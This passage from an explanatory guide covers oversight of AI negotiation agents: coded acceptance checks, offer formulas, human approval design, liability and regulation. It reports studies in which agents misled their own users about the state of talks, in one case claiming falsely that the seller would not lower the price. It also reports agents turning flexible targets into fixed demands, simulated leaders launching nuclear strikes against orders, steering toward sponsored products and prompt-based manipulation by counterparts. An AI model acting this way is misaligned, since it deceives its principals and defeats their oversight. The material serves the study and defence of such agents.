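The smaller model also went back to making losing sales. When no deal was possible, it sold to GPT-4.1 at a loss 4% of the time before training, 0.5% after imitation and 4% again after reinforcement learning. Against o3-mini, which was not used in its training, it did so 6.5% of the time after reinforcement learning. This happened because a losing deal earned zero for its outcome in training, the same as walking away, so a model that always tried to close lost no reward when it should have refused. The researchers suggest an explicit penalty for losing deals, which they have not tested.

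### An acceptance check for the bicycle

A few lines of code can do what neither the prompt nor the training did reliably. This check follows the buyer's longer mandate, with its $3 charge for each day after Wednesday and its $15 for Saturday delivery:

```
limit = 70 + 15 * saturday_delivery - 3 * days_after_wednesday
gain  = limit - price

if past_deadline or already_bought:            refuse
else if gain < 0:                              refuse
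else if gain < 10 or new_damage or other_terms: ask the buyer
else:                                          allow
```

The software has to run the check on offers the agent makes as well as those it accepts, because the seller can complete a sale by accepting the agent's offer. In the following invented log, every offer is for collection on Wednesday.

| Seller's latest price | Agent's command | Buyer's gain | Result of the check |
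|---|---|---|---|
| $90 | Offer $50 | $20 | Allow |
| $80 | Offer $58 | $12 | Allow |
| $75 | Accept $75 | −$5 | Refuse |
| $75 | Offer $60 | $10 | Allow |
| $64 | Accept $64 | $6 | Ask the buyer |

Just before the third command, the seller wrote that someone else was coming to see the bicycle at five. The agent decided that $75 was close enough and tried to accept. The software blocked the command and told the agent only that its mandate didn't allow the deal. Leaving out the limit matters because an agent that reads "the maximum is $70" may repeat it to the seller.

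If the $75 had included Saturday delivery, the same code would have calculated a limit of $85 and allowed the deal. The delivery term therefore has to come from the seller's formal offer. If the agent fills it in from the conversation, the check may count "I could probably drop it off" as a promise even though the seller hasn't committed to deliver.

On an ordinary messaging app, the seller has no formal commands, so the software has to hold back any message from the agent that contains a price or sounds like an acceptance until the terms pass the check. Otherwise the agent could agree to $75 in words without using the command.

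#### How well such checks work

*Organizational Control Layer* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested checks of this kind on a seller's agent that faced 50 difficult scripted buyers. Some buyers made absurdly low offers, while others tried to extract private information or make the agent abandon its role. The seller's limit was 90 and the buyer's was 120. The table shows the results with Alibaba's Qwen-plus as the seller.

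| Safeguard | Talks with a rule broken | Deals with no rule broken | Average rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94% | 6% | 3.1 |
| Rules in the prompt | 98% | 2% | 3.0 |
| Check on the seller's lowest price only | 42% | 50% | 3.3 |
| All checks, refusal only | 0% | 60% | 8.5 |
| All checks, with a replacement offer | 0% | 94% | 3.1 |

Writing the rules into the prompt had no measurable effect. Blocking bad actions in code stopped all of them, but many negotiations then ran out of time. When the software replaced blocked actions with permitted ones, nearly all negotiations ended in a valid deal.

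But breaking the rules often did the seller no harm. One rule barred it from quoting more than the buyer's secret limit. Quoting above that limit loses the seller no money, and the seller's own firm could not enforce the rule without knowing the limit. In a separate run with OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, the reported earnings imply an average price of about 119 without checks and 109 with them. The unchecked seller broke a rule in 88% of talks, but few of its sales can have been below 90. The rule-breaking percentages are therefore a poor estimate of how many losing deals a check prevents, and Liang and Xu's 19.2% for weak models is a better guide.

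Shi and colleagues' software replaced a price below the seller's limit with the limit itself, which leaves the seller no gain and shows the buyer how low the seller will go. A bicycle buyer's software should replace a bad offer with its next planned offer, such as the $60 in the log, instead of the buyer's $70 limit.

#### What the check lets through

The check would allow the agent to pay $60 to a seller who would have taken $40. It doesn't catch poor deals within the limits, so the principal still needs market prices and the tests from earlier sections. The check also depends on a correct limit. If the buyer forgets that delivery is worth $15, the code will reject good offers, and if someone types 700 instead of 70, it will allow almost any price.

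Harmful terms are harder to catch because nobody can list them all. The bicycle check sends any unlisted term to the buyer, but only if the term appears in the formal offer. A price check alone would also have approved the site purchase in Zhu and colleagues' test, because the obstacle was the site's use, not its price.

Shi and colleagues' privacy rule looked for words such as "password" and "bank account". It would miss an agent that promised to send payment details later, and it could block a harmless warning never to share a password. To find missing rules, they had software propose new ones whenever a deliberately vulnerable agent broke its policy. Only three of the 26 kinds of rule passed testing, and all three were about privacy. With new buyers, these three cut the share of hostile negotiations with a violation from 57% to 31% and blocked nothing in ordinary ones. Adding one rule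 of each of the 26 kinds worked about as well against hostile buyers, but caused mistaken blocks in 13% of ordinary negotiations. A firm that adds a rule after every incident should therefore test each one on ordinary negotiations too.

An agent that bargains with several sellers might accept two reasonable offers and buy two bicycles at $55 each when the buyer wants only one, so the check asks whether the buyer already has one. *Parallelism or Concession?* (2026), a design for bargaining with many sellers at once, penalizes every acceptance beyond the first. If three sellers each have an independent 50% chance of accepting, the buyer has an 87.5% chance of getting at least one bicycle, but also a 50% chance of getting more than one. Shi and colleagues tested a rule against duplicate orders in a simulated shop. It stopped all 12 duplicates and allowed all 12 normal orders.

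### Letting a program choose the offers

The check only intervenes when the agent is about to make a mistake. In a stricter design, suggested earlier as a way to keep the limit secret, a program chooses every offer and the language model only writes the messages. He, Chen and colleagues (2018) used a similar split, before current models, in *Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues*. One component chose an action such as "propose $50" and another turned it into a sentence.

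The second component can use the prompt that Zhang and colleagues wrote for their scripted counterparts. It gives the model an action and price that are "already fixed" and instructs it to repeat the exact price and add no information. Since a model can fail to follow its prompt, the software should also check every number in the message against the chosen offer before sending it.

#### A formula for one price

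Nguyen, Wang and Bras (2026), in *Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation*, use a formula for a broker who buys transport from trucking companies:

offer in round t = opening + (t ÷ T)^(1/β) × (target − opening)

T is the number of rounds, and β controls how quickly the broker concedes. Suppose the broker has five rounds to buy a bicycle, opening at $40 with a target of $60. With β at 0.4, it would offer about $40, $42, $46, $51 and $60. With β at 3, it would offer about $52, $55, $57, $59 and $60. The offers end at the target, so a seller who works out the pattern still doesn't learn the buyer's $70 limit.

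Nguyen and colleagues set β by dividing 3 by the percentage gap between opening and target, so the broker gives way quickly when little money is at stake and holds out when more is. In their tests, this gap was at most 10% at the start. The bicycle's gap is 50%, which makes β 0.06, so the buyer would still be offering about $40.50 in round four and then jump to $60. Anyone who borrows the formula has to choose a new constant for their market.

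In freight, the target can also change during the talks, for example when fuel prices move. The program then recalculates the curve but never lowers its offer. If the new target is below its last offer, it repeats that offer.

The researchers compared this program with a small open model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B, which chose its own prices against the same scripted truckers. The program reached agreement 64.4% of the time and the model 69.6%, a difference that could be due to chance. In completed deals, the program saved 69% of the price range and the model 64%. With failed talks counted as zero, the program saved about 44% and the model about 45%. The program never took back an earlier offer, while the model did so 2.6 times per negotiation, though its prompt did not forbid this.

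The program failed mostly with stubborn truckers. It reached agreement with only 4% of those who barely moved from their opening price, while the model reached agreement with 33%. The program's formula ignores how the other side behaves, which is also its main protection against manipulative messages. But unless someone has written code to handle it, a seller's honest remark about a bent wheel can't affect the price either.

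de Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra and colleagues (2026), in *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us*, ran a tougher comparison in a simulated freight market, where agents competed with rivals on their own side. Nine open language models with up to 72 billion parameters lost 32 of 36 comparisons with the two strongest programs and won none. The models were small or old by current standards, and the researchers work for a freight technology company. One model, Llama 3.3 70B, earned the highest average profit of all when buying transport, although its lead could be chance. Another almost never got a deal because it took more than 90 seconds to answer on the researchers' computer.

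Programs can also fail in conditions their developers didn't plan for. One of the trucking programs had learned by practising in isolated negotiations. It won business 62% of the time when customers and truckers were equally numerous, but only 16% when customers were scarce and rivals could take them. A firm should test a bargaining program in a market as competitive as its own.

#### Deals with several terms

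A program is most useful when a deal has several terms, because it can compare combinations exactly. Under the mandate's formula, the bicycle buyer gains $20 from either $50 with collection on Wednesday or $65 with delivery on Saturday. The program can offer both and let the seller choose. Given the limits in the opening section, the seller gains $10 from the first and $20 from the second, and will probably choose delivery. The agent finds the better deal without revealing what delivery is worth to the buyer or knowing what it costs the seller. Cosentino and colleagues' agents often failed to make such trades even when they knew the other side's priorities.

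Kwon, Hae and colleagues (2025), in *ASTRA*, tested a solver of this kind on negotiations over camping supplies. It looked for the division that maximised

own score + (1 − λ) × partner's score

up to a ceiling on the agent's own score. GPT-4o set λ near 1 when the partner was greedy and lower when the partner was generous, then chose among the solver's best offers. In completed deals, the agent averaged 24.3 points with the solver and 20.8 without it. But it also walked away from 16% of talks instead of 4%, so its average over all talks rose only from 20.1 to 21.2. Against partners with instructions to be greedy, it walked away 85% of the time. The solver found better offers, but the rules for when to give up cost the agent much of the benefit.

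### Limiting rounds and words

A limit on the number of rounds stops two agents from haggling forever, but it can also end talks that were about to succeed. When Shi and colleagues cut the limit from ten rounds to four and left the prices unchanged, the agreement rate fell from 100% to 72% without their checks and to 78% with them. Talks had been taking about five rounds, just over the new limit. A firm should look at how long its successful negotiations take before it sets a limit.

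A known final round also gives power to whoever makes the last offer. If the seller makes a final offer that the bicycle buyer can only accept or reject, a buyer who cares only about this deal should accept $69, because a gain of $1 is better than nothing. If the buyer makes the last offer, the seller should accept $41 by the same reasoning. A platform can reduce this advantage by choosing the final proposer at random, or by ending the talks after a number of rounds that neither side knows in advance.

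Some systems go further and allow only numbers. This blocks invented deadlines, flattery and hidden instructions, and stops the agent from leaking an address. It can also block the explanations that make a deal possible. Miceli-Barone and colleagues removed the messages from negotiations with a small model trained to bargain hard as a seller. In one condition, its agreement rate fell from 63% to 2.5%, though the few remaining deals were still at high prices. When they removed the messages for a model trained as a buyer, its effect on price nearly disappeared.

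A numbers-only rule can also favor buyers or sellers, depending on the model. In Liang and Xu's experiment, it raised the buyer's share with GPT-5-mini from 41.9% to 51.3% but helped sellers with two of Google's models. The rule suits repeat orders for standard goods, where there is little to explain. Before adopting it, the firm should run the same purchases with and without messages and compare both the prices and the number of failed deals.

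### Improving a deal after both sides have agreed

All the rules so far apply before anyone signs. In 1985 the negotiation scholar Howard Raiffa proposed adding a stage afterwards, which he called a post-settlement settlement. Once the parties have reached a deal, a neutral outsider looks for a better one, and the first deal stands unless both sides accept the replacement.

Yang and Nyarko tested this with 344 people who negotiated in pairs over the sale of a web domain. The buyer owned a small business, and the seller was a geography teacher who had bought the domain by mistake. Some pairs kept the deal they had agreed on. In the other pairs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 interviewed each person privately for three minutes about what they wanted. A second step combined the deal and both interviews into a new proposal, which each person accepted or rejected without seeing the other's answer.

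Both people accepted in 65 of 75 pairs (87%). On a scale from 1 to 7, average satisfaction with the final agreement was 5.64 with this stage and 4.90 without it, a difference of 0.74 (plausible range 0.38 to 1.11). People with the extra stage also rated the agreement fairer, but no clearer.

The proposals kept the price the same in 73 of 75 pairs and lowered it in the other two. They added terms that people had rarely discussed, such as when the buyer would pay, who would cover the fees and how the seller would transfer the domain. Only 16% of these pairs' original agreements contained any term besides the price, but every proposal did.

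#### Why people can say more once they have a price

Before the parties agree on a price, each has good reason to hide information the other could use against them. If a buyer reveals that they need the domain for a product launch next week, for example, the seller could hold out for more. Once the seller has agreed to $2,500, the buyer can mention the launch without risking a higher price, because they can reject any replacement and keep the original deal. Yang and Nyarko cite an earlier auction experiment with a similar pattern, in which suppliers recommended the buyer's preferred location 42% of the time when asked before the auction and 94% of the time once they had won.

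This protection has limits. A supplier that learns about an urgent deadline this year may remember it when the contract comes up for renewal. The proposal can also reveal a secret, since a new clause requiring transfer by Friday suggests that someone is in a hurry. People who expect a second stage might also put less effort into the first, but the experiment shows no sign of this. Pairs who knew a second stage was coming included extra terms in the first stage slightly more often than the other pairs did.

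Earlier software for post-settlement settlements had less success. In one large study that Yang and Nyarko describe, 163 pairs reached a deal that could have been better for both sides, 52 entered the extra stage, and only 21 improved their deal. People had to reopen the negotiation themselves and could not revise the preferences they had stated at the start, which takes much more effort than a short interview and one yes-or-no decision.

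#### Whether acceptance proves that both sides gained

Yang and Nyarko take the 87% acceptance rate as a sign that the model routinely found deals that helped at least one side and harmed neither. But acceptance shows only that both people preferred the proposal, or at least didn't object to it, after reading that the system was designed to find "win-win improvements". Their bonuses depended on the quality of the whole agreement, including its other terms, so a longer agreement may have looked safer. The experiment gave no exact value to any term, so nobody can calculate whether each person gained.

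The unchanged prices are another reason for doubt. Suppose the bicycle buyer and seller have agreed on $55 with collection on Wednesday, so each gains $15. Adding Saturday delivery at the same price would raise the buyer's gain to $30 and cut the seller's to $10. Raising the price to $65 as well would give each of them $20. A mediator that adds terms without changing the price can share the benefit fairly only if the terms help both sides. An obliging seller might still accept delivery at $55 without working out the cost.

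The higher satisfaction scores aren't conclusive either, because the comparison group had no interview. Yang and Nyarko acknowledge that the extra attention or the promise of a better deal may explain part of the difference. A stronger test would give each side a private scoring formula and count how often both scores rise. It could also include a group that has the interview but receives no new terms.

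The experiment involved people, but two agents could use the same procedure if software calculated each side's gain. The acceptance check in the code would then need to compare a replacement deal's gain with the gain from the deal the principal already has, instead of with zero. Otherwise the bicycle buyer's agent could replace a $55 deal with a $68 deal that has the same collection date, and the buyer would get a question about the narrow margin but no warning that the new deal costs $13 more.

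## Human approval and responsibility for the result

When the acceptance check sends a deal to the bicycle buyer, the buyer still has to notice what is wrong with it. People can catch problems that no formula covers, for example if the buyer has borrowed a bicycle since writing the mandate. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed 203 software developers who use coding agents. When the developers stepped in, they mostly corrected a task the agent had misunderstood and seldom stopped a risky action. Approval is suited to catching misunderstood tasks, because the principal knows best what they asked for.

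Approving a finished deal can't undo what the agent did while negotiating, and it may already have given out the address or turned away a better seller. A reviewer who only approves purchases never sees the failed talks, so an agent that refuses half of the deals it should accept can look perfect. Reviewers can also make a good deal worse, as people's edits sometimes did in Zhu and colleagues' chip game.

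### When a review is worth its cost

A review pays for itself when

chance of a bad deal × share of bad deals the reviewer catches × loss avoided > cost of the review

Suppose 2% of a firm's supplier contracts are bad, each bad one costs the firm $5,000, and reviewing a contract takes $30 of someone's time. The reviewer must catch at least 30% of the bad contracts for the reviews to cover their cost. A reviewer who catches half of them saves an average of $50 per review, but one who catches a fifth saves only $20, which is less than the review costs.

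A reviewer may catch a smaller share of problems as the number of reviews rises, so reviewing everything can be worse than reviewing a selection. In an invented example, a firm has 1,000 contracts, 20 of them bad. Its software flags 100 contracts for unusual terms or thin margins, including 15 of the bad ones.

| Policy | Bad contracts caught | Loss avoided | Cost of reviews | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
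| Review all, catching half | 10 | $50,000 | $30,000 | $20,000 |
| Review all, but catch only a fifth through fatigue | 4 | $20,000 | $30,000 | −$10,000 |
| Review the 100 flagged, catching half | 7.5 | $37,500 | $3,000 | $34,500 |

The rule leaves out good deals that the reviewer wrongly refuses. If a good contract is worth $500 to the firm and the reviewer refuses 5% of good contracts, each review costs another $24.50 on average (0.98 × 0.05 × $500). The reviewer who catches half of the bad contracts is then no longer worth the expense.

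A firm can estimate the chance of a bad deal from the tests in earlier sections, but it will rarely know what share of bad deals its reviewers catch. It can measure this by adding invented bad contracts to the review queue, using software to keep any approved ones from taking effect. If a reviewer catches 12 of 40, the estimate is 30%, with a plausible range of about 18% to 45%. That range includes the break-even point, so the firm would need to test more invented contracts before deciding.

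The rule shows whether adding a review is worth the money, but the deals may still be too risky to delegate. Even with the better reviewer, missed mistakes cost the firm an average of $50 per contract. For irreversible actions, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) proposes a permanent approval floor, under which the agent always needs a person's permission, however well it has performed. It also recommends giving the agent only the access it needs for the approved action, so that a mistaken approval can't do wider damage. For example, a firm could issue a payment authorisation that covers only one supplier and one amount.

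### Why reviewers agree too easily

People tend to rely too heavily on automated systems, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. They follow wrong advice and overlook problems the system hasn't flagged. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI. Participants were less likely to correct wrong labels when a correction took extra work or when they had a favourable view of AI. An approval screen with a large "accept" button and a long form for refusals therefore encourages people to approve wrong outputs.

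A firm can test its reviewers by having the agent recommend one of two offers at random. Reviewers who judge for themselves should choose the recommended offer about half the time. If they choose it much more often, they are deferring to the agent.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that supervising agents weakens the abilities it requires. People who approve one request after another stop paying close attention, and those who no longer do the work themselves lose the skill to judge it. Their position paper draws on research from many fields but doesn't measure how fast a contract reviewer's judgement declines. Studies of software developers already show part of the pattern. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, 61% of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote still often approved at least one type of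 action without a close look. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which combines interviews with a survey of 115 people in software jobs, found that people decided what to permit more by rules of thumb, such as how familiar or risky a task seemed, than by fully assessing what the agent was about to do.

People don't defer to everything a model suggests. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) reports that neither AI nor human advice changed how participants split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Most people already have some idea of how generous they want to be, whereas someone reviewing a supplier contract may have no opinion until they read the agent's summary.

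Whether people decide before or after seeing the model's advice probably matters too. In the chip game, users of the coach decided whether to accept an offer before they saw the model's comment, and they almost always kept their first decision. Deciding first protected them from bad advice, but it also led them to ignore good advice from a model that played better than they did.

#### Two ways to ask people less often

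People can reduce fatigue by writing general permissions in advance. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), researchers randomly assigned some participants to do this. These participants' policies blocked less overreach, so the agent carried out more actions unrelated to its task. This is a reason to test a mandate's permissions on examples before relying on them, as with the ranking test for preferences.

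Another option is to have a second agent imitate the manager and approve routine deals. *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (2026) compared people's answers with those of agents they had helped to design. The agents matched people better in scenarios where people tended to agree with one another, so that a match depended less on what the agent knew about the individual. An agent imitating a manager may therefore do well when most people would agree, but fail when the manager's judgement differs from other people's.

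### How an agent behaves when its user is around

Involving the principal can also change how the agent bargains and what it reports. Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, ran 11,200 negotiations with eight models in seven games, including the sale of a bicycle for between $650 and $750. In half of the negotiations, each agent had only a written description of what its principal wanted. In the other half, one agent could consult its principal before and during the talks and needed the principal's consent to close a deal. Another model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, played the principal.

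The agents with users won 13.7% more on average. They made smaller concessions, and in some games they opened more aggressively. But in 14.3% of negotiations they misled or wrongly pressured their own users, mostly by misreporting the talks. In one sale, an agent urged its user to accept, claiming that the seller would not lower the price, though the seller had never said so. Misconduct towards the counterpart rose from 2.6% to 5.5%. None of this misconduct was associated with better results.

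Pan and colleagues then changed the user's part, using four of the models. The changes in payout are relative to negotiations without a user.

| What the user could do | Change in payout | Negotiations with misconduct towards the user |
|---|---|---|
| Give guidance, answer questions and consent to the deal | +24.0% | 13.4% |
| The same, and read the whole negotiation | +22.2% | 13.9% |
| Give guidance and answer questions, with no consent step | +22.5% | 4.3% |
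| Give guidance at the start, then reply "I'll leave it to you" | +18.6% | 9.7% |
| Reply only "I'll leave it to you" | +0.9% | 8.5% |

Most of the gain came from the conversation at the start, which fits the evidence from Project Swap that agents often know too little about their principals. The consent step added almost nothing to the payout and was associated with three times as much misconduct. These results are weak grounds for abolishing approval, because an agent that never has to present a deal has fewer occasions to misreport one. The simulated user also had an exact formula for the value of every deal, so it had no forgotten wishes or changed plans to raise when asked for consent.

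Giving users the full record did not make the agents more accurate either. But the figure measures only what the agents reported, and a user who reads the record might still catch a false report in time.

In the games that were only about price or splitting a sum, any higher payout one side won by bargaining harder came from the other side. In two games where players divided several kinds of items and could both benefit from trades, involving a user made no significant difference to payouts. Pan and colleagues gave only one side a user in the main experiment, so a buyer and a seller who both stay involved can't each expect to gain 13.7%.

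Some agents also presented flexible preferences as fixed. One user called a figure "a strong target, not a hard minimum", but the agent told the counterpart that it was non-negotiable. This happened in 17.4% of negotiations with a user and 2.9% of those without one. In a real sale, the principal could lose a deal they would have taken.

Misconduct towards the user ranged from 1.6% with GPT-5.6 Terra to 50% with Claude Haiku 4.5. Another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, judged what counted as misconduct. Its labels agreed well with one researcher's, but the two were compared on only 20 negotiations. A firm should run the same comparison on its own agent, with real employees as the users if it can, because nobody has yet shown that agents treat people the way they treated these simulated users.

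### What a reviewer should see

Since agents misreport negotiations, ordinary software should build the approval screen from the formal offers and the mandate. The agent's own summary can come last. For the bicycle, the screen might look like this:

```
Proposed deal:       $64, collect on Wednesday
                     Your limit: $70    Your gain: $6
Best offer refused:  $72 with delivery on Saturday (still open)
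                     Your limit: $85    Your gain: $13
Not verified:        "someone else is coming at five"
                     "only two years old"
```

What would you do?   [accept]  [refuse]  [keep bargaining]

The agent's recommendation appears after you answer.
```

A buyer who saw only "I got it down from $90 to $64" would probably accept. The third line shows that the agent turned down a better deal, perhaps because it compared $72 with $64 without accounting for delivery.

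Showing people the refused alternative is also the best protection against an agent that favours someone else's interests. The newsletter The Commonplace (2026) summarises two preregistered experiments by Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro with 2,012 people. Conversational agents led users to choose randomly selected sponsored products at nearly three times the rate of a traditional search, and few users noticed. The users approved these choices in a sense, but people can't choose an alternative they never saw. Stanford HAI's *Designing Loyalty* (2026) describes agents that compare prices with what they have learned about a user's willingness to pay, and then buy with stored payment details. If the shop paid such an agent a commission, the agent would have a motive and the means to overcharge the user. The software should therefore collect the alternatives from the original search results, before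 the agent narrows them down.

| Part of the screen | Error it should expose | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Limits and calculated gain | Losing deals, bad arithmetic | Software checks tested; their effect on a human reviewer is untested |
| Best refused alternative | Steering, missed trades | Untested |
| Unverified claims | Lies the agent believed | Untested as a list for reviewers |
| Own judgement first | Deference to the agent | Tested on other decisions made with AI advice, not on negotiated deals |
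| Agent's explanation last | Misunderstood instructions | Mixed; explanations can increase deference |

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises the research behind the last two rows. Asking people to decide before they see an AI's recommendation reduces over-reliance. Explanations can increase over-reliance, but they help when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with doing the whole task. A reviewer can easily check "Your limit is $70 and the price is $64", but a page on market conditions is harder to check and may persuade the reviewer because it looks thorough.

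*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* suggests a stricter exercise that would also suit large contracts. Before seeing the answers, reviewers predict what an action will affect, find the evidence for the agent's claims and say how they would reverse the action. A purchasing manager, for example, might have to name the cancellation clause before approving a contract. This takes time, so it should be used only for contracts where the review rule justifies a much higher cost per review.

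The agent also has to ask the user at the right moments. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) found that asking the user was associated with staying within the user's authorisation. But its simulated users followed a nearly fixed script. Real users get tired of questions, and how an agent words a request may influence the answer, so the benefit of asking could be smaller in practice.

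### Simulated crises between states

The review rule is hard to apply when one mistake could be catastrophic, because nobody can estimate the probability of the mistake or sensibly value the loss. Researchers have studied such cases by having models play national leaders in a crisis. The crisis is also a negotiation, in which leaders make threats rather than price offers and failure to agree may lead to war.

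In the best-known early study, Rivera and colleagues (2024) put language models in charge of simulated countries while another model described the consequences of their actions. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that every model tested showed significant initial escalation. Peaceful actions were more common overall, but most of the models occasionally chose violent or nuclear escalation. A 2025 study of 12 newer models found similar behaviour, and better reasoning didn't prevent it. Some models in that study launched nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders. An order in the prompt evidently didn't stop them, just as instructions often failed to prevent losing deals.

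In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) gave newer models a longer game. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 crises between two nuclear powers. On each turn, each side assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, and chose a public signal and a private action, which didn't have to match. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. No model chose to give way or withdraw, although some reduced the level of violence. Threats led to escalation more often than compliance.

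Against the other models, GPT-5.2 lost all of its games without a deadline but won 75% of those with one, while Claude Sonnet 4's win rate fell from 100% to 33%. Each percentage comes from only a few games, and the scenarios with deadlines also had different stakes, so the deadline may not explain the whole reversal. It is still worth including deadlines in commercial tests, because a firm that has only tested its agent without one doesn't know how the agent will bargain at the end of a quarter, when the human reviewer is also short of time.

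These games can't predict how often a model would escalate a real crisis. Every contest in Payne's tournament ended with a winner, which may have encouraged the models to play for victory, and the software sometimes replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one to imitate accidents. Comparisons with people have also given conflicting results. Payne cites a 2024 study in which models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a crisis between the United States and China. But in *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (2026), simulated groups were more cautious than people about judging an adversary's intent. People tended to take deaths as a sign that the adversary had acted on purpose, while the models focused on the phrase "without further information" and avoided drawing a conclusion, so a small change of wording might have changed their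 answer.

Researchers can make the comparison more systematic by using historical records. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) compares models' moves in an imagined dispute over Greenland with those of real governments in territorial disputes involving superpowers between 1945 and 2015. Even a close match would not show that a model would behave the same way if it had reason to think the crisis was real.

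One example in a simulation is enough to show that a model can make a certain mistake. If that mistake would be intolerable, adding a reviewer is a weak safeguard. A reviewer who catches nine errors in ten reduces a risk of 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, which is excellent for ordering office supplies but still unacceptable for using nuclear weapons. It is safer to let the model advise but give it no means of carrying out the action.

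### Who is bound by the agent's deal

A human agent who exceeds their authority may be personally liable, but a software agent has no money or legal personality, so a counterpart with a complaint will turn to the person or organization it acts for. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

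The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting in 2024. A model law has no legal force until a country enacts it. Under this model law, a contract can be valid even if no person reviewed what the software did. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, an action by the software counts as the action of the person who uses it for that purpose. But one party can't rely on an action by the other party's system if the other party could not reasonably have expected that action and the first party knew or should have known this.

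If a country has enacted these rules and the bicycle buyer's agent accepts $75, the buyer would probably have to pay, because the $70 limit was secret and the seller had no reason to think anything had gone wrong. If the agent had agreed to $7,500, the seller should have realised it was a mistake. A seller who got the $75 by hiding an instruction to the agent in a message would also have trouble arguing that the buyer expected it. But a principal ordinarily can't use these rules to get out of a mildly bad deal, so the acceptance check has to run before the agent commits.

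An agent can also promise things that its principal doesn't control. *Trilemma* (2026) simulates colleagues dividing up work through their agents. In one case, Carol's agent offered a colleague seats in a steering group's meetings, although Carol wasn't a member of the group and may have had no seats to give. The colleague's agent had already accepted when Carol's agent told her that she could "ratify or claw back" the offer. By then she could only break a promise made in her name or try to keep it, so the principal has to approve an offer before the agent sends it.

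#### What regulators expect

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight for high-risk systems. As Mitchell and colleagues summarise it, overseers must be able to spot anomalies, interpret the output, guard against automation bias, and override or reverse what the system does. They object that such rules list what overseers must do but seldom address whether a person can do it at every decision.

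Most haggling falls outside this duty, because the Act's list of high-risk uses covers areas such as hiring, credit and access to essential services. An agent that buys a bicycle isn't covered, but one that helps an employer decide on applicants or terms of employment may be. The Act originally set August 2026 as the date for most of these requirements. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for the listed uses and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. A firm should check which date now applies to its system.

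*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, distinguishes three settings by who can set the rules. The government funded the work but hasn't committed itself to the conclusions. A company that runs every agent in a process can change or stop any of them. In a marketplace with shared rules, it controls only its own agent and has to rely on the operator for the rest. On the open internet, there may be nobody in charge. A purchasing agent can move from the first setting to the third when someone lets it email unknown suppliers, which leaves its owner less able to correct a mistake. Approval thresholds should therefore depend on where the agent is bargaining as well as on the amount.

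#### Loyalty to the principal and fairness to the other side

Anthropic has been asking law firms how lawyers defend a client without crushing the other party, according to Loupia (2026) in *Les agents IA négocient à votre place* ("AI agents negotiate in your place"). The company reportedly wants to understand this before letting its own agents negotiate.

Lawyers are a useful model because their duty to the client has limits. Under the American Bar Association's model rules, a lawyer may not make false statements of material fact to others, but a remark about what price a client would accept ordinarily doesn't count as one. By that standard, the bicycle buyer's agent might falsely say "$55 is as high as I can go" but could not invent a rival seller. The buyer's mandate is stricter and rules out anything untrue. A principal who wants the looser standard has to say so and be willing to answer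 for what the agent then claims.

Sellers' duties are also open to debate. Kern (2026), in *Anthropic's AI Debate Exposes Consumer Rights Blind Spot*, interviews Zach Shefska, whose company CarEdge sells automated negotiation to car buyers. Shefska accepts that a dealer may check whether an agent is authorised, but argues that a dealer who would give a person a written price needs a compelling reason to refuse the same price to that person's agent. CarEdge would profit from such a rule, though that doesn't make the argument wrong. Shefska also mentions a planned protocol from Meta and the software company Sierra that would let businesses recognise authorised agents. A dealer could then tell whose agent it was dealing with, but still couldn't tell whether the buyer had approved a particular price.

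#### Who answers inside the firm

People's instincts about blame may not match the law or the firm's rules. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants read about a person and an AI that together hacked into bank accounts and stole money. When one told the other exactly what to do, participants blamed the human more, regardless of who gave the order. When the instruction was only to make money, they put more blame on whichever one decided to hack. A bad contract is much less serious than theft, but an employee who approves one negotiated by an agent could easily get most of the blame, even if the screen didn't show the better offer.

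Before the agent starts work, a firm should therefore decide who is responsible for the limits in the mandate and who can stop the agent at once. The reviewer needs enough time, the right to refuse without a long justification, and a record of what the screen showed when they approved. The contract with the software supplier should specify who pays if the acceptance check fails, because the firm will usually have to honour the deal with its counterpart and recover the money afterwards.
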